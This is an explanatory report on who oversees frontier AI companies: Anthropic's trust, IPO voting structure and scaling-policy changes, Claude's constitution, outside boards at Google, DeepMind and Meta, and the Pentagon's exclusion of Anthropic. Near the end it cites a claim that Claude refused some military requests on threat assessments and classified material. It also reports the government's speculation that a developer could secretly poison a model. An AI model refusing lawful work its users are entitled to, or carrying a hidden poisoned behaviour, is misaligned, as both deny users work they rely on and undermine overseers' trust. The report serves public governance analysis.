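Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and has kept a way to undo it. Most changes to the trust require agreement from the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But under what Anthropic calls "failsafe" provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains directors, on the theory that the company will have less need to correct the design and more to lose from undoing it.

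Critics object mainly to this clause. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Anthropic has not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) considers Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but notes that a supermajority of investors can end it.

The size of the required supermajority has never been easy to find out. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it at 75 per cent of voting power for the period before November 2025. An automated check of that entry found that a 75 per cent vote was only one of two routes, and that the other depended on majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. The 75 per cent excluded non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares.

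Less information is public after that date. loops read the company's charter in October 2026 and found no clause letting stockholders override the trust. The charter's one procedure for converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement or a voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors, so anyone relying on the trust as a safeguard could not learn what it would take to abolish it.

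Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic but owned no voting shares when the 2024 post appeared, so they could not apply commercial pressure by voting in a supermajority. Both companies could still use their leverage as suppliers.

### What the stock-market filing changed

Anthropic filed publicly for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and began trading in November (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. Under the filing, a company belonging to the seven co-founders also receives a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

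The co-founders decide by majority how to vote this share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four people can therefore outvote every public investor. They cannot use the share to elect the trust's directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors and other stockholders elect three. The trust's majority therefore depends on the seventh director, whom it nominates but cannot appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

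Nasdaq normally requires a nominating committee of independent directors. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's control of the board is therefore the legal basis for letting an executive help choose the seventh director, on whom that control depends. That director may still side with the trust, but if he or she sided with management, the trustees could not replace him or her on their own.

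Because of the filing, the founders and employees may now be able to overrule the trust if they act together, according to thezvi. Employees receive a class of stock with votes on limited matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, Anthropic's insiders have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised by threatening to resign in 2023.

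Control should shift again as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, their special share disappears and the board divides into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for new shareholders to take over quickly. The trust would then have the strongest position in the company. If the trust's stock ever passed to someone else, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but a body with no financial stake would no longer choose them.

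### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's rules for releasing dangerous models are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 and has revised several times. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board and the trust.

Version 3.0 of the safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies on published risk reports. Anthropic uses these reports to assess the dangers of its models and explain why it chose to continue developing and deploying them. The reports cover both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that from competitors' existing models. For example, a model that could help attackers might have high overall risk but low marginal risk if a competitor already sold a model equally useful to them.

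*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes approval by the board and the trust as an additional commitment for special cases, where Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Management therefore seems to decide in ordinary cases, while the trust has something close to a veto when the company defends a model by arguing that others are already as dangerous.

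This is the trust's most direct influence over releases, and it applies where outside judgement is most useful, because a company under competitive pressure is badly placed to decide alone how far its competitors' behaviour excuses its own. But management writes the assessment, so it also has a large say in whether a decision counts as resting on marginal risk.

In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the trust a way to check what management tells it. The trustees can now request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). If the reviewers find that a report is wrong, the trustees would still have to persuade the board to act on that finding.

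### The dropped pledge

According to its announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the original policy implicitly required a temporary pause in training more powerful models if their development outran Anthropic's safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped this requirement. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

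The board could approve or reject this change. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the rule Anthropic announced in 2023 required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, but not to get its consent. The trustees could only advise against the change or try to replace the directors who voted for it. No regulator or court had to agree, because the pledge was a company policy and not a legal duty.

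Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, less careful companies would still build dangerous models. The careful developer would also lose its influence over the industry and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. According to GovAI, Anthropic can use risk reports to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptable, even if it decides to proceed. The company took the same position in its stock-market filing. thezvi reports that, apart from letting in embedded evaluators, Anthropic will not slow down unless the industry does so together.

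The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a pause by one company of several might delay a dangerous capability by only a few months. But a pledge that lapses when competitors are close is weakest just when companies are tempted to take risks, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead. Judging models by their marginal risk has a similar weakness if every developer does it. Each new model raises the level of danger against which the next company measures its own, so small increases could add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

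thezvi's criticism of the filing is that Anthropic downplays both the danger and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety. Investors reading a prospectus are not an audience to whom a company would naturally stress such costs, so the document is imperfect evidence of what Anthropic would do. Nor does the loss of a pledge mean that companies never stop. OpenAI halted some training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later the same year.

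The change replaced a rule with a judgement, so critics who could once check whether Anthropic had met a stated condition now have to ask whether the board and the trust judged well. The trust gained a right of approval, but the board can rewrite the policy that grants this right after consulting the trust. If the 2023 rule still applies, the directors could remove the trustees' veto even if the trustees objected.

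### The constitution's final say

Anthropic also wants its models to accept its authority. In January 2026, it published a constitution for Claude that describes how it wants the model to think and behave. Under this constitution, when those entitled to instruct Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say by default.

Anthropic bases its authority to oversee Claude on current laws and norms, which make it responsible for the model's training and oversight, and not on any claim to special wisdom. It also reasons that a model choosing a different overseer, or none, would be dangerous in itself. Claude may object, and may decline to take part in something it finds seriously wrong, but it should not resist correction by deceiving people or sabotaging their work.

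In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The company says it has internal mechanisms to keep its official channels from training or deploying Claude harmfully, and that it hopes to strengthen them in ways that make it easier for outsiders to trust the company.

The case for a model obeying official processes is stronger than the case for the processes themselves. If nobody can yet verify a model's judgement, letting it pick its own supervisor would be reckless, even if the official supervisor is mediocre. But the executives, directors and trustees described above ultimately control those processes. Anthropic bases the processes' authority on current law, so a statute that gave a regulator the last word would presumably change whose decision counts as official.

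### Whether the trust can restrain the company

The best argument for the trust is that trustees with no shares can weigh a costly delay without thinking of their own losses. At OpenAI in 2023, employees' equity was one reason the board's decision did not hold. Anthropic's founders have far more at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the prospectus, puts Dario Amodei's holding at about 245 million shares. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth some $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it.

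Having nothing to lose does not by itself give trustees a reason to act. A trustee who let a dangerous model through or blocked a harmless one would suffer mainly in reputation. Either error would harm the trustee far less than it would harm the company or the public. Whether trustees intervene depends on their character and on how much they know, and the trust relies partly on Anthropic for both.

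Anthropic chose the first trustees and takes part in consultations about new ones. The trustees are still fairly free to disagree with the company, since they have no shares and can re-elect one another. A greater danger than compliance may be that they share the company's assumptions. Trustees whom Anthropic selected for their understanding of AI's risks and promise may well accept that the company must stay at the frontier, which is the assumption that most needs questioning when it wants to release a risky model.

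The trustees' dependence on management for information is easier to fix. The power to request outside reviews is an improvement, but giving the trust its own staff, with access to test results before a release, would help more.

The law probably lets Anthropic's directors act on the trustees' concerns. A commenter on the forum version of the 2023 announcement argues that a public benefit corporation's board could dismiss its chief executive at great cost to shareholders and still win in court if it had used a reasonable process to weigh their interests. The commenter doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by HeadTopics, also thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point.

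The hardest objection to meet is that the trustees answer to no one outside. Directors can lose their seats if the trustees dislike their explanations, so the trust is a forum in Bovens's sense, but the trustees themselves have to satisfy only one another. They elect their successors, and according to loops the trust does not have to file anything publicly. In its account of the trust, Anthropic mentions no outsider comparable to the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's foundation. The people who can overrule the trustees are founders, employees or other stockholders, whom the trustees are supposed to restrain.

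## Outside boards set up by companies: Google, DeepMind and Meta

A company can also ask people outside the company to review its decisions. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, these reviewers do not elect directors, so their influence depends on how the company has promised to use their opinions. Google promised its external AI council very little in 2019. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, negotiated for much stronger commitments but did not get them. Meta gave its Oversight Board final authority over individual posts, but not over company policy or AI models.

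### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, including a behavioural economist, a philosopher and a retired diplomat. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Kent Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, wrote that members would consider hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The announcement did not give the council power to block a product, nor did it require Google to respond to its recommendations.

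Two members drew objections, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI for drone imaging. Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, caused more outrage. On 1 April thousands of employees circulated a petition for her removal, citing her comments about transgender people and immigration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had resigned two days earlier.

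Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, by adding a note to the top of the original blog post. The council had probably not met. Google could have replaced James or defended her, but closing the council was easier because no contract or charter prevented it. Employees, who had no official say over the council's membership, again had more influence than a formal body. They used it to affect who would advise Google, so the episode doesn't show how the company would have treated advice it disliked.

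### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders had sought a stronger arrangement before they sold the company. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told the Oxford Martin School that DeepMind chose Google partly because it promised a neutral ethics and safety board. He believed Google's offer was not the best financially, though he took no part in the negotiations.

The two companies reportedly put their agreement in a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, drawing on an article in the magazine *1843*, reports that the contract prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. On paper, the board's power went well beyond giving advice, because it could have kept such a system from Google, DeepMind's owner. But outsiders did not know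 who sat on the board, and all three DeepMind founders were rumoured to be members. If so, the board would have protected the founders from Google but would not have been an independent check on the founders themselves.

DeepMind also created a public panel for its health projects, which included work with British hospitals. The panel first met in June 2016 and planned to publish annual findings. Google reportedly disbanded it in April 2019, the same month it closed its AI council, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

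Meanwhile, DeepMind's managers were asking for more independence from Google. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. According to Fudzilla (2021), Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, told staff on a video call that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, who had moved to Google, already sat on that board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join it.

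A board of senior managers works for the company whose decisions it reviews, though its members may well understand a product better than outsiders do and can presumably get a project changed. It is unclear what became of the earlier contract. After DeepMind sold itself, it could ask for independence, but Alphabet could refuse, and apparently did so without having to give a public reason.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

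Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and the company's failure to control hate speech in Myanmar. The board chose its first cases in October 2020. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and, more recently, Threads. A panel of five members normally hears each case, and the board publishes its reasons, including any dissent.

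Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust so that it cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding salaries. Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. The board says that Meta cannot take this money back and that the trust can spend it only on the board. This protection covers past contributions, but Meta decides whether to add more.

Meta also picked the board's first co-chairs and then selected the other original members jointly with them, under the charter published by the Oversight Board (2023). A committee of the board now proposes candidates, the members vote on them, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in all. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content.

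Meta chooses the trustees, however, so it can influence appointments to the board. That influence is indirect and slow, because the trustees can reject candidates but the board's members nominate them. Amending the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board. On these points, the board is better protected than Google's council was.

### Binding on posts, advisory on policy

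The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) commit Meta to complying within seven days when the board decides that a post should stay up or come down, unless doing so could break the law. Meta also looks for identical posts in a similar context and acts on them if it has the technical and operational capacity. The bylaws require Meta to respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but not to follow them.

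Even the Oversight Board's binding rulings depend on Meta's promise to follow them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, points out that the rulings "technically bind no one" and that the board exists only as long as Meta wants it to. The article also says the board has immensely consequential power. Both claims can be true because Meta has so far chosen to keep its promise. By the board's own account, Meta has followed its rulings on particular posts.

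A more practical limit is that the board judges posts under Meta's own content policies and values. It pays particular attention to human rights norms and can criticise a policy, but Meta writes the policies. If Meta relaxes a rule against some kind of abuse, the board has less basis for ordering such posts removed. In Bovens's terms, the board is a forum that can impose real consequences for a decision about one post. For a policy decision, it can demand an explanation but impose no consequence except bad publicity.

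The board also hears very few cases. In 2024, people and Meta submitted 558,235 appeals and the board issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Of those decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the board uses when Meta has already admitted its mistake and reversed itself. The ratio understates the board's influence, because the board looks for cases that could guide many others.

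The process is also slow. The committee that selects cases can take 90 days, and the board then aims to decide a standard case within another 90. A case could therefore take six months, which would be far too long for a disputed model release. An expedited review takes at most 30 days but requires Meta's referral or consent. In the meantime, Meta decides what happens to the post.

### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

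The board reports that Meta had implemented, was working on or already did 74 per cent of the 317 recommendations it had made since 2021. The breakdown is less flattering. By 18 August 2025, published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60, or 19 per cent, and partly implemented another 47. Meta reported progress on 89. It also reported that it had implemented 47 others, or already did what they asked, without publishing evidence. It declined 46 and omitted or reframed 26. (These categories add up to 315, so the table does not quite match the total.)

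The Oversight Board writes in its later five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the board's recommendations. That figure seems too high if it uses the same categories, since published evidence supported full or partial implementation of only about a third.

By its own count, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). A Meta appendix sorts 89 of them by status: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and 2 with no further updates. The board checks Meta's claims and asks for proof, but it needs Meta's data, and Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board* reports that the company isn't always forthcoming. No outside auditor is involved in either count.

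Even so, some of the changes are substantial. Meta had removed posts from Iranian protesters containing a slogan that can mean either "death to" or "down with" Khamenei, the country's supreme leader. The board argued that the protesters were using it as political rhetoric, and Meta reversed its decision. Instagram posts with the slogan then rose by 29 per cent across the same accounts, groups and pages.

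The board also persuaded Meta to end its blanket ban on using "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr", for people Meta had designated as dangerous. The word had caused more removals under Meta's content rules than any other word. The board's opinion was only advisory, but Meta changed the rule for everyone on its platforms.

The best case for Meta's board is that it publishes reasoned decisions against the company that funds it, and the company often gives way. Paolo Carozza, one of the co-chairs, credits Meta with accepting scrutiny that "other companies have not yet embraced", and the board says in its five-year review that no other social media platform has set up anything similar. The board also acknowledges there that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. Neither Google's council nor DeepMind's ethics board left a public record that would allow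 a similar assessment.

### The policy changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta also relaxed hate-speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people, and stopped proactively looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts (Engadget, *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*). Zuckerberg argued that the earlier approach had led to too much censorship. Many observers thought he wanted to please the incoming Trump administration.

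These decisions were much larger than one about any single post, but Meta didn't have to consult the board about them. It can choose to ask for a policy opinion before changing a rule. The only such opinion the board published in 2024 was about the word "shaheed", so Meta made the changes without a published opinion on them. Meta may have spoken to board members privately, but a private briefing would not have given the public any reasons.

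In April 2025, the board criticised Meta for making the changes "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. It also recommended that Meta study the effectiveness of Community Notes, the user-written corrections that replaced the fact-checkers, as Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* (2025) reports.

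Meta did later ask the board for an opinion on expanding Community Notes to other countries. By then the American fact-checkers had gone, and the question was how to extend the new system. In September 2026 Meta was planning to test the notes in 16 South American countries, according to FinanzNachrichten's German report *Meta* (2026). The board saw advantages for free expression but warned against abolishing independent fact-checks.

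The board can still overrule Meta on individual posts. That same month it ordered Meta to remove a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated video, that showed a British local politician and contained hate speech against refugees. Meta had left the video up, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. The board called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026). Meta had to remove the video but did not have to change the rules.

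### Why nobody inside Meta can overrule Zuckerberg

Meta's shareholders elect its directors, as in an ordinary company, but Meta has two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of all the shares, all of them Class B, and everyone else holds Class A. The founder's share of the votes is then 10*x*/(10*x* + 1 − *x*), which exceeds one half when *x* is greater than one-eleventh, or about 9 per cent.

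In 2025, Zuckerberg held roughly 13 per cent of Meta's shares but roughly 60 per cent of the votes. He can therefore decide who sits on the board of directors even if every other shareholder votes against him. The directors could still refuse to approve a decision or try to dismiss him, but he could replace them using only his own votes, whereas Altman needed a staff revolt and Microsoft's support to return to OpenAI in 2023.

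This power has limits. Directors owe legal duties to the company, other shareholders can sue, and employees can leave. But none of these limits gives an internal body the power to reverse a decision to release a model before users have it. The Oversight Board can't do so either, because it has no say over directors or executives. The arrangement does help accountability in one way. It avoids the problem of many hands, because everyone knows that Zuckerberg is responsible for Meta's largest decisions, even if nobody in the company can make him answer for them.

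### AI models and the board's future

The Oversight Board has no authority over the release of Meta's AI models. Its charter limits it to powers over content, which its bylaws define as posts, photos, videos and comments created by users. The bylaws also exclude private messages and everything on WhatsApp and Messenger. The board can review an AI-generated video once someone posts it on Facebook, but not the decision to release the model that made it.

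The board has been moving towards AI in other ways. In July 2026, when it had 20 members, it published research on whether leading language models, including one of Meta's Llama models, restrict political speech. Carozza told Engadget that the results pointed to "extended censorship by proxy" across borders, according to *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Meta had no role in the research, but the report contained only suggestions, and no AI company had to respond to them.

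Meta could widen the remit with the board's agreement, since the bylaws let them add other services. Instead, it has been spending less on the board. Earlier in 2026, unnamed sources told Platformer that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. They also said that Meta was referring fewer cases, according to *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. In May the board announced another $13 million from Meta to keep it running through 2028. The original $130 million was meant to last six years, or nearly $22 million a year.

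One option is for the board's trust to create a new body to work for other technology companies. The board has held preliminary talks with AI companies, but none has publicly shown interest, according to the Engadget report *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Meta would first have to approve changes to the board's legal documents, and it had not indicated whether it would.

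## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who decides what a model may be used for

A large customer can have a great deal of say over AI models, whereas Meta's Oversight Board has none. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic lift two limits on how the military could use Claude. Unusually for a dispute over deployment, the government wanted fewer restrictions on the model than its developer did. Anthropic refused, and the Department excluded it as a security risk. One federal court has since ruled against the government, while another has upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute.

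### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts alongside Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

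National-security agencies used a version of Claude, Claude Gov, under looser rules than those for Anthropic's commercial customers. The rules allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

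In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Department contract for AI services.

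Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave separate reasons for each refusal. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

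Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. He said the Department would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic in a post of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the Department to make the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

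The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) states that it received a letter on 4 March but did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

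### Two supply-chain statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar wording:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, or otherwise subverting a national-security system | sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, extracting data from, or otherwise manipulating covered technology |
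| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | unlawful, 27 August 2026 | upheld, 25 September 2026 |

A designation under § 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for systems used in intelligence, military command or weapons. The Secretary must first determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to committees of Congress. The statute does not let him control other agencies' purchases or make defence contractors drop a supplier from unrelated work.

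Under § 4713, the Department ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It is uncertain how far the restriction on contractors extends, for example whether it covers using Claude in accounting software that only indirectly supports a military contract.

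Using these powers against an American company over a contract clause was new. Congress wrote § 3252 out of concern that a globalised technology industry had exposed the military to attack, and the Department's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The California court's examples of comparable government labels were the listing of a Chinese technology company as a military company and of Iranian opposition groups as terrorist organisations. Notice & Comment, a law blog, calls § 4713 "rarely used" and points out that the Department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

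### The case in California

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. Her order left the Department free to stop using Claude and to switch suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). If the Department was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). She thought the government had instead set out to punish the company.

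The government appealed on 2 April without seeking an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. A judge can give this kind of final ruling without a trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute. Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary.

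Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The Department also tests each new model before use. In court the government dropped its original claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try to do the same, so Anthropic differed only in its public disagreement with the Department.

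She also found that the Department had skipped required steps. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote this assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure.

On the constitutional claims, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Michael was still close to a deal the day after the designation, and the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in April. She also cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. That is weaker evidence by itself, since a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, but it is hard to see why anyone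 would compel a suspected saboteur to supply software.

The government won on one main point, because Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked any constitutional authority for his order. But Lin permanently blocked the designation, MeriTalk reports. The government had already conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company.

### The case in the D.C. Circuit

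The second lawsuit went directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, which on 8 April refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The three judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But they agreed to hear the case quickly, and lawyers argued it on 19 May.

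On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of § 4713 when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. He wrote that the statute's definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble.

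This can be true even if, as Lin found, the two usage limits were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on military systems. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests before delivering it and still have no control over it afterwards. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, says the appeal record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Such refusals would be a practical problem for a military user even if nobody at Anthropic intended them.

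The majority also accepted that the Department could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, according to National Law Review. It rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Department had acted because of the refused contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy. It held that a chance to object afterwards satisfied due process, given the need to act quickly.

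Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. This matters for AI because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The law firm analysis in National Law Review goes further and suggests that a software company could qualify for designation merely because it can cut off a customer who does not pay.

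On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What the government could and could not do

The two final rulings conflict more over motive than over the statutes. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under § 3252, which requires an adversary. But Lin thought officials were punishing speech, while Katsas thought they were responding to a contract dispute. The two judges were reviewing different orders, though both orders came from the same dispute in the same week.

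The Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. It cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott, and the D.C. ruling does not bar other agencies from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic's refusal was expensive, but the government did not get either use it had asked for. Hegseth chose to exclude the company rather than compel it under the Defense Production Act.

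The courts also acted at different speeds. Lin blocked the measures before her within 17 days of the lawsuit. The § 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout, and the 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed around 1 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, the Department may by then have rebuilt its systems around competitors' models.

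Congress could settle the matter for future disputes. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing in San Francisco, mentions a defence bill that would forbid designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. Amending § 3252 alone would do little, because the exclusion still in force is based on § 4713.

### When a refusal becomes a veto

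The government argues that decisions about what the military may do belong to the president, whom voters choose, and Congress, which makes the laws. No one elected Anthropic's executives, and the trustees who choose some of its directors answer to nobody outside. The government also argues that if every supplier attached moral conditions to its products, commanders would have to plan around many companies' views and might discover a restriction only when a lawful mission depended on the restricted use.

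Michael told the California court in a declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, a company executive could have decided during an operation whether it went ahead. That would be hard to reconcile with what Amodei wrote in February, that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

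The case for Anthropic is that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers dangerous. Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The military therefore lost one product but kept all its lawful options. The government's power would be closer to absolute if it could also punish suppliers for refusing, because developers are among the few outsiders who can object before a secret use begins. The phrase "all lawful uses" also lets the Department decide for itself, at least at first, what the law allows.

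The strength of each argument depends mostly on whether the military has another supplier. If only one company could supply a capability, its refusal would work as a veto, and the democratic objection would be much stronger. If several companies are willing to supply it, one company's refusal is neither a veto nor much of a check. Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the Department from asking OpenAI for the same thing.

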